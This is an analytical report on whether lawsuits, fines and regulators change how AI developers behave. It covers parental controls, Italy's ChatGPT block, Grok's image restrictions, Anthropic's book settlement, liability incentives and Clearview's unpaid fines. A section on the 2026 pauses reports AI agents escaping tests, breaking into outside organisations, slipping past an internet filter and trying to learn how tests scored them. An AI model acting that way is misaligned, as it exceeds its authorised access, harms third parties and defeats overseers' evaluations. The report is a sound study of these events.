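OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes controls that apply once a parent and a teenager link their accounts. ChatGPT then reduces the graphic, romantic and violent material it shows the teenager, and the parent can block ChatGPT at certain hours or turn off its memory, voice and image features. If the system detects signs that a teenager may be thinking of self-harm, trained staff review the case and can alert the parents. But the teenager has to agree to link the accounts, so the controls don't protect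 teenagers who keep their use of ChatGPT secret. A teenager can also unlink the accounts later, though the parent will be told.

If OpenAI had already planned the controls, the lawsuit can't have given it the idea, but may have led it to release them sooner or make them stronger. An internal schedule from before 26 August would settle this. The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT’s new parental controls* (2025) reports that the controls came after the lawsuit and that OpenAI developed them with Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates entertainment for children. OpenAI's announcement does not mention the Raines.

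OpenAI said that the attorneys general of California and Delaware helped inform its approach to parental controls. Both were then reviewing the company's plan to restructure its business, and in early September they wrote to it about safety, citing a young Californian's suicide and a murder-suicide in Connecticut. Their objections could have delayed or blocked the restructuring, on which billions of dollars of investment depended. Damages for one death would have cost OpenAI far less. Fear of the law may therefore explain the parental controls even if the Raines' claim for damages had little influence, though this is an inference from what was at stake.

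OpenAI went further in August 2026. ChatGPT now applies stronger protections automatically when users say they are 13 to 17 or the system estimates that they are under 18, as OpenAI describes in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The protections no longer depend on a teenager's consent, but parents still can't read the chats and OpenAI does not promise that every answer will be suitable, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. By June 2026, more than 20 suits were pending against OpenAI, according to Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*. The later suits may have kept the project moving, but they did not start it, because OpenAI had said in September 2025 that it was building the age-prediction system and so must have decided on part of this design before most of them.

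### When a regulator can close the market

Italy's data protection authority got results faster than any of the private plaintiffs. On 31 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, citing a recent data breach and the lack of both a legal basis for training on personal data and an age check. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, and the authority then listed the changes it wanted. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April after publishing clearer privacy information, letting people object to the use of their data for training, and asking Italian users to confirm their age.

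There is little doubt that the block caused OpenAI's changes, because the company could not lawfully reopen in Italy without satisfying the authority. Unlike an ordinary fine, the block took effect at once, and OpenAI's losses grew every day until it complied. But an order of this kind compels a company more than it deters one, and a company that complies has not necessarily become more afraid of breaking the law in the future.

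Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, twenty months after ChatGPT had reopened in Italy. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly twenty times its Italian revenue for the period in question, and appealed. A Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026. The fine came too late to cause the changes OpenAI made in 2023, though fear of one may have contributed. A developer that considered only the fine would conclude that it can break privacy law in Italy and eventually pay nothing, but the 2023 block suggests that it can also lose a national market overnight.

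xAI had a similar experience with Grok, its chatbot, which is built into the social network X. In early January 2026, users were asking Grok to edit photographs of women and children so that they appeared nearly naked. India had demanded action on 2 January, and the European Commission had told X to preserve its documents. On 9 January xAI limited image generation and editing on X to paying subscribers. The British government complained that this merely turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service.

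Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the next two days. On 12 January Ofcom, the British regulator, opened an investigation under a law that allows fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide revenue. California's attorney general announced a separate investigation on 14 January, and the same day X said it would prevent all users, including subscribers, from using Grok on the network to put real people in revealing clothing.

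Two changes in six days is very fast, and the second was stronger than the first, which suggests that the growing official pressure mattered. Its effect can't be separated from that of public anger, because regulators and the public were responding to the same images. xAI's owner, Elon Musk, had dismissed much of the criticism as an excuse for censorship, so a sudden change of conviction is a less likely explanation. Reuters reporters found weeks after the restrictions that Grok still sometimes produced sexualised pictures of people, even when told that those people had not consented.

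No fine had forced either change. In both cases regulators could see the problem for themselves, because anyone could check whether ChatGPT asked for a user's age or whether Grok would undress a person in a photograph. Xiao and colleagues conclude that cases brought by regulators led to concrete consequences far more often than cases brought by private parties, although regulators may have chosen clearer violations.

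### Anthropic and the pirated books

The best evidence that the law changed a developer's mind concerns copyright. In 2021 and 2022, Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated books. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup found in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that the company had later become "not so gung ho about" training on them "for legal reasons". In February 2024, it hired the former head of partnerships at Google's book-scanning project, then spent many millions of dollars on printed books, which it cut up and scanned.

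Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024, six months after it made that hire, so the company had changed how it acquired books before these authors sued. Anthropic explained the change in its own words, in internal evidence that became public only because of the lawsuit. Evidence of this kind is missing for GPT-4o's launch.

But Anthropic kept the pirated files. Alsup held that training on the books was lawful, as was scanning copies the company had bought, but that building a permanent library of pirated books was not. The switch to buying books, which Anthropic had made for legal reasons, protected it, but it still settled claims over the pirated copies for $1.5 billion.

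The settlement pays about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. The developer could have owed far more, because American law allows up to $150,000 per work for wilful copying, or about $72 billion in total. Even at $3,000 a book, buying is cheaper than pirating unless the risk of being caught is very small. If a used copy cost $10 to buy and scan, a developer concerned only with money would pirate the book only if the chance of having to pay the $3,000 was below about one in 300.

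Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files, but the settlement covers only past conduct and gives it no permission for future training. The practical lesson is that developers should buy their books, which they can do without the authors' permission. The sanction changed conduct in a specific way because the law was fairly clear and the lawful alternative was cheap. Developers that want to stop their agents from escaping a test can't buy a similarly ready-made solution.

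### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some work on their models in the summer of 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. A month later, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

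OpenAI paused again in September, and this time the pause included most testing and use of its most capable models with tools such as web browsers. The Press Trust of India, following OpenAI's report, traced the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past an internet filter and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead connected it with agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. The filter incident had apparently harmed nobody and outsiders had not noticed it, so public and official pressure is a better explanation for the pause if the government websites were the cause.

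Eight states sued OpenAI in October and California sued in November, after the pauses, so those suits can't have caused them. The threat of liability could still have deterred OpenAI, because a company may act when it expects a claim, and its lawyers could have foreseen the legal risk of an attack on another company's computers. Florida had already sued in June over other harms. According to Axios, the FTC had also begun investigating AI developers before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

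The penalties look too small to explain the pause. At the reported $70 billion a year, OpenAI earns about $2.7 billion in two weeks. If delaying its next model by two weeks cost it 1 percent of that, the pause would cost $27 million. California's penalty would be only $400,000 if the court counted violations narrowly, as in the earlier example. Expected penalties justify the pause only if courts count violations much more broadly. A possible court order controlling how OpenAI trains its models is a stronger reason to pause, because it could last far longer than two weeks.

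OpenAI had a direct commercial reason to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably keep to its authorised tasks and businesses that let it into their computers would soon have noticed. Concern about customers explains the training pauses less well, since customers do not see training runs. Concern about reputation fits the August pause, which followed weeks of bad publicity. It fits the decision to withhold Astra less well, because the public had not seen the model's failures and OpenAI drew attention to them by announcing the delay.

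Pressure from staff is harder to assess. Coxon's departure from Anthropic can't have prompted its pause, because he left afterward, in September. Engineers at both companies may have argued for the pauses, as OpenAI's safety staff allegedly argued for more time in 2024, but no public account shows that they forced the decision.

Concern about losing control of its agents best explains the details of OpenAI's response. The company paused the kinds of work in which agents had escaped, resumed its large training run once it had tighter controls, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November even though nine states were suing it by then. A company afraid mainly of lawsuits should have become more cautious as the suits multiplied. But the tighter controls would also have lowered OpenAI's expected liability, so lawsuits may still have influenced the company.

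This concern could be self-interested. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them. A developer can't learn much from a test that its model is trying to cheat, and agents that break into another company's network might also damage the developer's own. OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore have had a reason to stop and repair their systems even without tort liability.

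The pauses are also evidence against a simple race in which each developer rushes ahead regardless of what its rival does. In February, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, yet six months later it paused some of its work. OpenAI had already announced its own pause, which would have made the delay less of a disadvantage. But both pauses were partial and lasted weeks. They show that a developer in a race will stop to fix a fault it has already seen, which is much easier than stopping for a danger that may never appear.

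### Did rivals change before anyone sued them?

Changes that a developer makes after being sued are the closest thing here to specific deterrence, although in most of these cases no court had yet punished anyone. General deterrence would involve changes by developers that had seen others sued but had not been sued themselves.

Garcia's suit against Character.AI seems to have had little effect on how other companies handled young people's use of chatbots. The suit made the danger public in October 2024, but OpenAI did not introduce parental controls until eleven months later, five weeks after the Raines sued it. In July 2025, two months after a judge allowed most of Garcia's case to continue, xAI launched a flirtatious animated companion in Grok. Both companies could have reasoned that their products differed from Character.AI's, and no court had ordered anyone to pay. By contrast, the American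 paper mills learned that their own regulator had actually fined another mill.

In October 2025, Meta announced controls that would let parents stop their children from talking to its AI characters. This isn't clear evidence that companies respond to other companies' legal trouble, because Meta was under pressure itself. Reuters had just published Meta's internal guidelines, which permitted "romantic or sensual" chatbot conversations with children, and states were suing Meta over its social networks. In August 2026, Meta agreed to settlements with states that could cost it about $18 billion and that require many changes to Facebook and Instagram, according to AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens the same month, but it can't have been reacting to the settlements, because the product took about a year to build.

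Lawsuits can also affect a defendant's rivals through new legislation. Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026) says the suits drew more attention from lawmakers, including those in California who passed chatbot safety laws in 2025. If a company changes its product because of such a law, the lawsuits have contributed to that change even if the company never followed the cases or feared being sued.

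Google's conduct in Europe is somewhat better evidence of deterrence. Six weeks after Italy blocked ChatGPT, Google opened its chatbot Bard to about 180 countries and territories but left out the European Union. It added the EU in July 2023, after Ireland's data protection regulator had asked for more information about privacy. Google had seen what happened to a rival that launched before answering regulators' questions, but the Irish regulator was also dealing with Google directly, so Italy's action was not the only reason for Google's caution.

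Anthropic's move to printed books is the clearest case of a developer changing its methods after lawsuits. The change began in early 2024, for reasons that Anthropic described as legal. Authors had sued OpenAI and Meta over books in 2023, and music publishers had sued Anthropic over song lyrics that October, but nobody had yet sued Anthropic over books.

Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2026 that Meta had also delayed a model, a version of Muse, because of safety and security concerns, but he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. Meta's agents had not attacked Hugging Face, so the company may have learned from OpenAI's trouble. It is impossible to tell from Zuckerberg's remark whether Meta learned to fear lawsuits or simply to check whether its own agents could escape.

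## Can liability lead developers to avoid blame instead of reducing risk?

A developer that fears lawsuits can make its model less dangerous or make itself harder to sue. Both responses suggest that its managers take the legal threat seriously, but only the first reduces the risk to other people.

Avoiding liability can also weaken a developer's incentive to take care. In the earlier example, where victims have only a 40 percent chance of making the developer pay, its expected liability is $20 million a year, and $20 million of safeguards would reduce that by only $10 million. Suppose its lawyers can cut the victims' chance of success to 20 percent for $2 million. That also saves $10 million, so the developer pays the lawyers and leaves out the safeguards, which would now save it only $5 million. If courts doubled the damages, the safeguards would save it $10 million after the lawyers' work,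 which is still less than they cost, so it would still leave them out.

### Why a developer might prefer not to know

The most worrying way to avoid blame is to decide not to look for danger. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan expands on a point from his earlier paper with van der Merwe. Any company that sells a risky product has a commercial reason not to investigate it, because bad findings can damage its reputation. Lawsuits add two more reasons, since the findings may help victims prove that the product caused their injuries, and may also show that the company knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages on top of compensation. A company that has found something alarming therefore has a reason not to study it further or tell anyone. In 1991, for example, DuPont's executives put off research into the chemical PFOA until someone sued.

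In a hypothetical example, a developer suspects that its model reinforces some users' delusions. If it is right, the model will cause $500 million of harm. Victims would have a 10 percent chance of winning in court, so the developer would expect to pay $50 million in damages. A study would identify a $20 million repair that halves the harm, but its findings might also raise the victims' chance of winning to 40 percent. The developer would then expect to pay $120 million, made up of $100 million in damages and $20 million for the repair. It would therefore save $70 million by not investigating, although the repair would prevent $250 million of harm. Even if the study itself were free, the developer would save money by investigating only if the victims' chance of winning then stayed below 12 percent.

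Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse for AI than for chemicals or cars. Regulators can order the makers of those products to test or recall them, but he sees no such regime for AI development. That is somewhat overstated, since the EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to assess their risks, and California requires large developers to report critical incidents. But a $1 million penalty for not reporting is a weak incentive to disclose an incident that might lead to a lawsuit costing hundreds of millions. Society also depends on developers to discover new dangers, because they employ most of the experts and control the models.

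Ramakrishnan considers strict liability at most a partial cure for this problem. Victims would no longer need to prove carelessness, but they would still have to prove that the model caused the harm, and evidence that a company knew of a danger could still increase the damages. He gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can log what customers do. If it publishes the weights, anyone can run a private copy, and the victims of a cyberattack may never prove which model the attacker used. The more dangerous kind of release is therefore also harder to trace. Under negligence, a jury might decide that publishing the weights was careless, but Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability has no similar way to offset the advantage of being hard to trace.

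His last step goes a little too far. Strict liability favours the riskier release only if publishing the weights makes attacks much harder to trace, because the developer also pays for any additional attacks that victims do trace to it. Suppose publishing doubles the number of attacks. The developer's expected liability rises by 60 percent if the chance of tracing each attack falls from 50 to 40 percent, but drops by 60 percent if that chance falls to 10 percent.

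For AI, Ramakrishnan's argument is still an inference from incentives and from lawsuits over other dangerous products. Outsiders could test it by comparing what developers study before and after a wave of lawsuits. If a developer did less research on emotional dependence after the suicide suits but kept studying risks that nobody sues over, that would support the argument. More research on emotional dependence, with published results, would count against it.

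### When a record helps the developer

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that good documentation lowers a responsible developer's liability. American courts judge a company by what is reasonable, even if its whole industry does less. In 1932, a court held that a tugboat without a working radio receiver fell short of this standard, although tugboats commonly had none. Voluntary standards for managing AI risks can therefore matter in court, and a developer that records how it followed them has evidence that it took care.

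Their best evidence is research on nuclear power by Decker and Rauhut, in which judges, attorneys and insurers confirmed that thorough records of how a company governs its risks can significantly reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get. This research relies on the opinions of people who influence such outcomes rather than a comparison of actual verdicts. The law also requires the nuclear and aviation industries to keep extensive records, so a missing safety file looks suspicious there, but an AI developer that never began a study has no missing file to explain.

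The Raine case shows both effects. Ramakrishnan points out that OpenAI's answer to the complaint cites its testing of GPT-4o, including tests on users' mental health, and the safety scorecard it published. The Raines' complaint relies on the claim that OpenAI cut its testing short. Testing records can help a developer defend itself if it acted on the results, but plaintiffs can use them as evidence against a developer that ignored the results.

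The harder case is a developer that finds a danger and reduces it without eliminating it. In the delusion example, if the jury treated the repair as good evidence of care and the victims' chance of winning fell to 5 percent, investigating and repairing would cost the developer $32.5 million, less than the $50 million cost of not investigating. Kierans and colleagues would then be right. If the jury instead treated the study as proof that the developer knowingly sold a dangerous model, Ramakrishnan would be right. Courts have decided too few AI cases for a developer to know which response to expect.

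The amount of paperwork a developer produces is a poor measure of its care. Kierans and colleagues cite a study of Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, which found formal compliance alongside "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts. A better sign of care is whether a developer's records include bad news and whether that news changed a decision. A scorecard on which every model passes meets neither condition. OpenAI met both when it announced that GPT-6.1 Astra had done badly in tests and would not go on sale.

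### Rewards for reporting

Authorities could encourage disclosure by reducing sanctions for companies that report their own failures, as Arlen and Kornhauser recommend for corporate crime. The large number of late reports from American chemical companies in 1991 suggests that leniency can lead companies to reveal a lot of hidden information.

This would be harder to make work for AI developers. A regulator can waive its own fine, but victims can still sue for damages, and the report may help them win. Waiving California's $1 million penalty would hardly matter to a developer that feared a $500 million claim. A legislature could stop victims from using the report in court, but that would make valid claims harder to prove. It could instead protect only the report and let victims obtain the underlying records, which would preserve more of the threat of liability but give developers less reason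 to report.

Ramakrishnan considers the reverse approach, in which a developer that lost a lawsuit would pay extra damages if it had not disclosed the harm or had not taken reasonable steps to discover it. In the delusion example, total damages would have to exceed $1.2 billion, or 2.4 times the original harm, before ignorance became the more expensive choice. He also suggests extra damages for developers that don't employ independent evaluators, and personal liability for directors if such a developer causes a catastrophe.

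All these sanctions depend on someone discovering the harm and winning in court, and a developer's silence makes both less likely. Ramakrishnan himself doubts that the sanctions would be enough. He concludes that the law must require developers to investigate risks before harm occurs and give independent parties the power to check that they do.

A company that looks harder for incidents will find more, so the number a developer reports doesn't show whether it is being careful or evasive. The incidents that California accuses OpenAI of not disclosing may have been trivial, or OpenAI may have feared the consequences of disclosing them. An independent auditor with access to the company's internal log could tell the difference by checking whether the serious incidents were the ones missing from the public list.

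### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

A company can also put itself beyond a regulator's reach. Clearview AI, an American company, has collected billions of photographs from the internet so that police can identify people by their faces. It doesn't develop general-purpose models, but few AI companies have resisted penalties for so long. Data protection authorities in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands have fined it about €100 million in total under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025) found that Clearview had paid none of it.

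Clearview says it has no offices or customers in the EU and that the GDPR doesn't apply to it. Its chief legal officer called the Dutch fine of €30.5 million "unenforceable," according to Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog* (2024). So far he has been right in practice, because no treaty lets European authorities collect such fines in the United States. When the Greek consulate in New York tried to deliver the notice of a €20 million fine, nobody from the company came to receive it. Greek officials told Solomon that they had imposed the maximum for its symbolic value and did not expect payment. In the economic model, doubling a fine adds no deterrence if there is no chance the company will pay it.

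Clearview's position is more than an excuse. It did appeal against a British fine of £7.5 million, and in 2023 a tribunal accepted that the UK's version of the GDPR did not cover it. *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal* (Crane, 2026) and Biometric Update's *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* report that a higher tribunal reversed that decision in 2025 and that the Court of Appeal heard Clearview's further appeal in October 2026. Clearview told the court that the British order to delete UK residents' data would put it out of business. It may care much more about such orders than about fines, though an order is just as hard to enforce as a fine against a company with no assets in the country.

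Regulators and campaigners have therefore turned to other targets. The Dutch authority warned Dutch organisations that they could face large penalties for using Clearview. According to NL Times, its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said it would investigate whether it could fine the company's directors personally. The campaign group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria in October 2025, noting that executives could face jail, particularly if they travelled to Europe. These threats might deter individuals even though the company has no European assets to seize.

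Refusing European customers, as Clearview does, is easy to distinguish from taking care, because it does not stop the harm at issue, which is the collection of Europeans' photographs. Clearview's former chief executive said the company could not delete French residents' data because it could not tell from a photograph whether someone was French. A more careful company would collect fewer of these photographs, and Europeans could check by asking what it holds on them. Solomon made such a request for one of its reporters and received no answer.

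Large AI developers could not copy Clearview without giving up their European customers, but they can delay payment. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reports that Ireland's data protection authority has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, including fines on Google, Meta and TikTok, but has received barely €20 million, less than 0.5 percent. A court must confirm each fine before it becomes payable. Ireland may eventually collect much of the rest because these companies, unlike Clearview, have businesses in Europe.

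### OpenAI's defences in Florida

In April 2025, a gunman killed two people and injured five at Florida State University. One victim's family has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT advised the gunman on his gun and on when and where he would find the most victims (CampusIDNews, *OpenAI facing lawsuits following Florida State dining hall shooting*). OpenAI says the chatbot did not encourage violence and gave factual answers that were widely available online.

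OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suits. In September 2026 it argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October it added that ChatGPT is not a product, and in November it asked the court to dismiss the amended suits (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). If the court accepts that ChatGPT is not a product, the families will lose their product liability claims but could still argue negligence. OpenAI would then have less reason to go beyond the precautions that courts consider reasonable.

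This argument does not prove that OpenAI is evading responsibility. A careful company's lawyers would probably make it too, and even Ramakrishnan, who wants courts to hold developers liable for negligence, is unsure whether courts should classify models as products. Companies can also fight a claim while improving their product. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 disputes over AI and found that organisations often denied responsibility or tried to restrict who could challenge them. Character.AI, one of these organisations, argued in court that its chatbots' words were protected speech, but it also stopped minors from having open-ended conversations with them.

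The Tumbler Ridge suits make the defence that OpenAI could not have known more troubling, because they rely on what the company had noticed about the attacker before the shooting. A developer that compared the two cases might conclude that not monitoring conversations at all is legally safer. This would be Ramakrishnan's perverse incentive applied to users instead of models. OpenAI does not seem to have drawn this conclusion, at least for teenagers, since its staff review signs that a young user may be considering self-harm.

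Independent testers could check whether OpenAI has become more careful by giving older and newer versions of ChatGPT the same series of questions about guns, crowds and publicity. If the newer versions detect the pattern and stop helping, OpenAI has reduced the risk, regardless of its defence in court. Changing only the warnings and terms of use would mostly protect the company from blame.

### Lobbying in Illinois

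Developers can also ask legislators to limit what they might owe. In 2026, Illinois passed Senate Bill 315, a law on advanced AI models, with the support of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July (WGLT, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The law requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and hire outside auditors. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $3 million. Legislators also added a clause stating that the bill gives private citizens no new way to sue (Schweikert, 2026, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*).

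This is weak evidence of avoidance, because the developers' support for the bill does not show that either of them asked for the clause, and the clause leaves existing negligence claims in place. The audits could also produce the kind of evidence that Ramakrishnan expects developers to avoid. TechNet, an industry group, objected to the audit requirement, while Anthropic's concerns led to amendments on issues such as auditors' qualifications and the protection of confidential information. The developers may have accepted the bill because a $3 million penalty is small and the law might discourage stricter ones, but the votes and public statements don't show whether this was their motive.

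Limits on liability can be part of a reasonable bargain. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what the American nuclear industry must pay after an accident, and Kierans and colleagues think a similar cap could persuade AI developers to accept demanding safety standards. A developer might want only the cap. If it still supports audits after legislators remove its protection from lawsuits, it probably values the audits, or at least doesn't fear them. Illinois postponed its law from 2027 to 2028, so developers that hire auditors before then will be doing more than the law requires.

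### Contracts that move the bill

Developers can use contracts to shift losses to customers, as Anthropic's liability caps are meant to do. Terms of service often specify which country's or state's law applies and which courts hear disputes, and Pi and colleagues observe that this steers complaints to places that favour the company.

In the earlier example, halving a model's errors would save $50 million a year. Suppose the improvement costs $20 million. A developer that has to pay for all the errors will make the improvement. If its contracts leave it with only a tenth of the cost of the errors, it would save $5 million, so it won't make the improvement unless customers can see it and will pay more for it.

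Moving responsibility to customers can still improve safety if they are better placed to prevent the harm. A hospital that agrees to check an AI system's advice needs to know how often the system is wrong and on which kinds of patient. With that information from the developer, the hospital can take more care. A contract clause that only makes the hospital responsible changes who pays for errors without reducing them. Workday, which sells AI software for screening job applicants, tried to shift responsibility to its customers in court. It argued that only the employers using its software made hiring decisions and could be responsible for discrimination, but the court rejected this.

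### Leaving a strict market

A developer that withholds a product from a country with strict laws may protect people or only protect itself. When Google delayed Bard's release in the European Union, Europeans could not use a product whose privacy protections their regulators had not finished examining. Withholding a product prevents harm to the people who would have used it, but people in the excluded countries also lose its benefits.

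Keeping a product out of a market protects people there much less when the harm crosses borders. Clearview's lack of European customers does not protect the Europeans in its database, and a model that helps criminals write malicious software can hurt people in a country where nobody can buy it. A developer that released such a model everywhere except the EU might reduce its exposure to European fines without making European computers any safer.

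Later versions of a product also help to explain why a developer delayed launching it in a strict market. If the developer used the extra months to add privacy controls and then offered them to everyone, the strict market's rules made the product safer for people elsewhere too. If it added the controls only where the law requires them, it took more care, but only for users in those places. If it eventually launched the same product with a longer privacy notice, the delay probably had more to do with legal risk than with safety.
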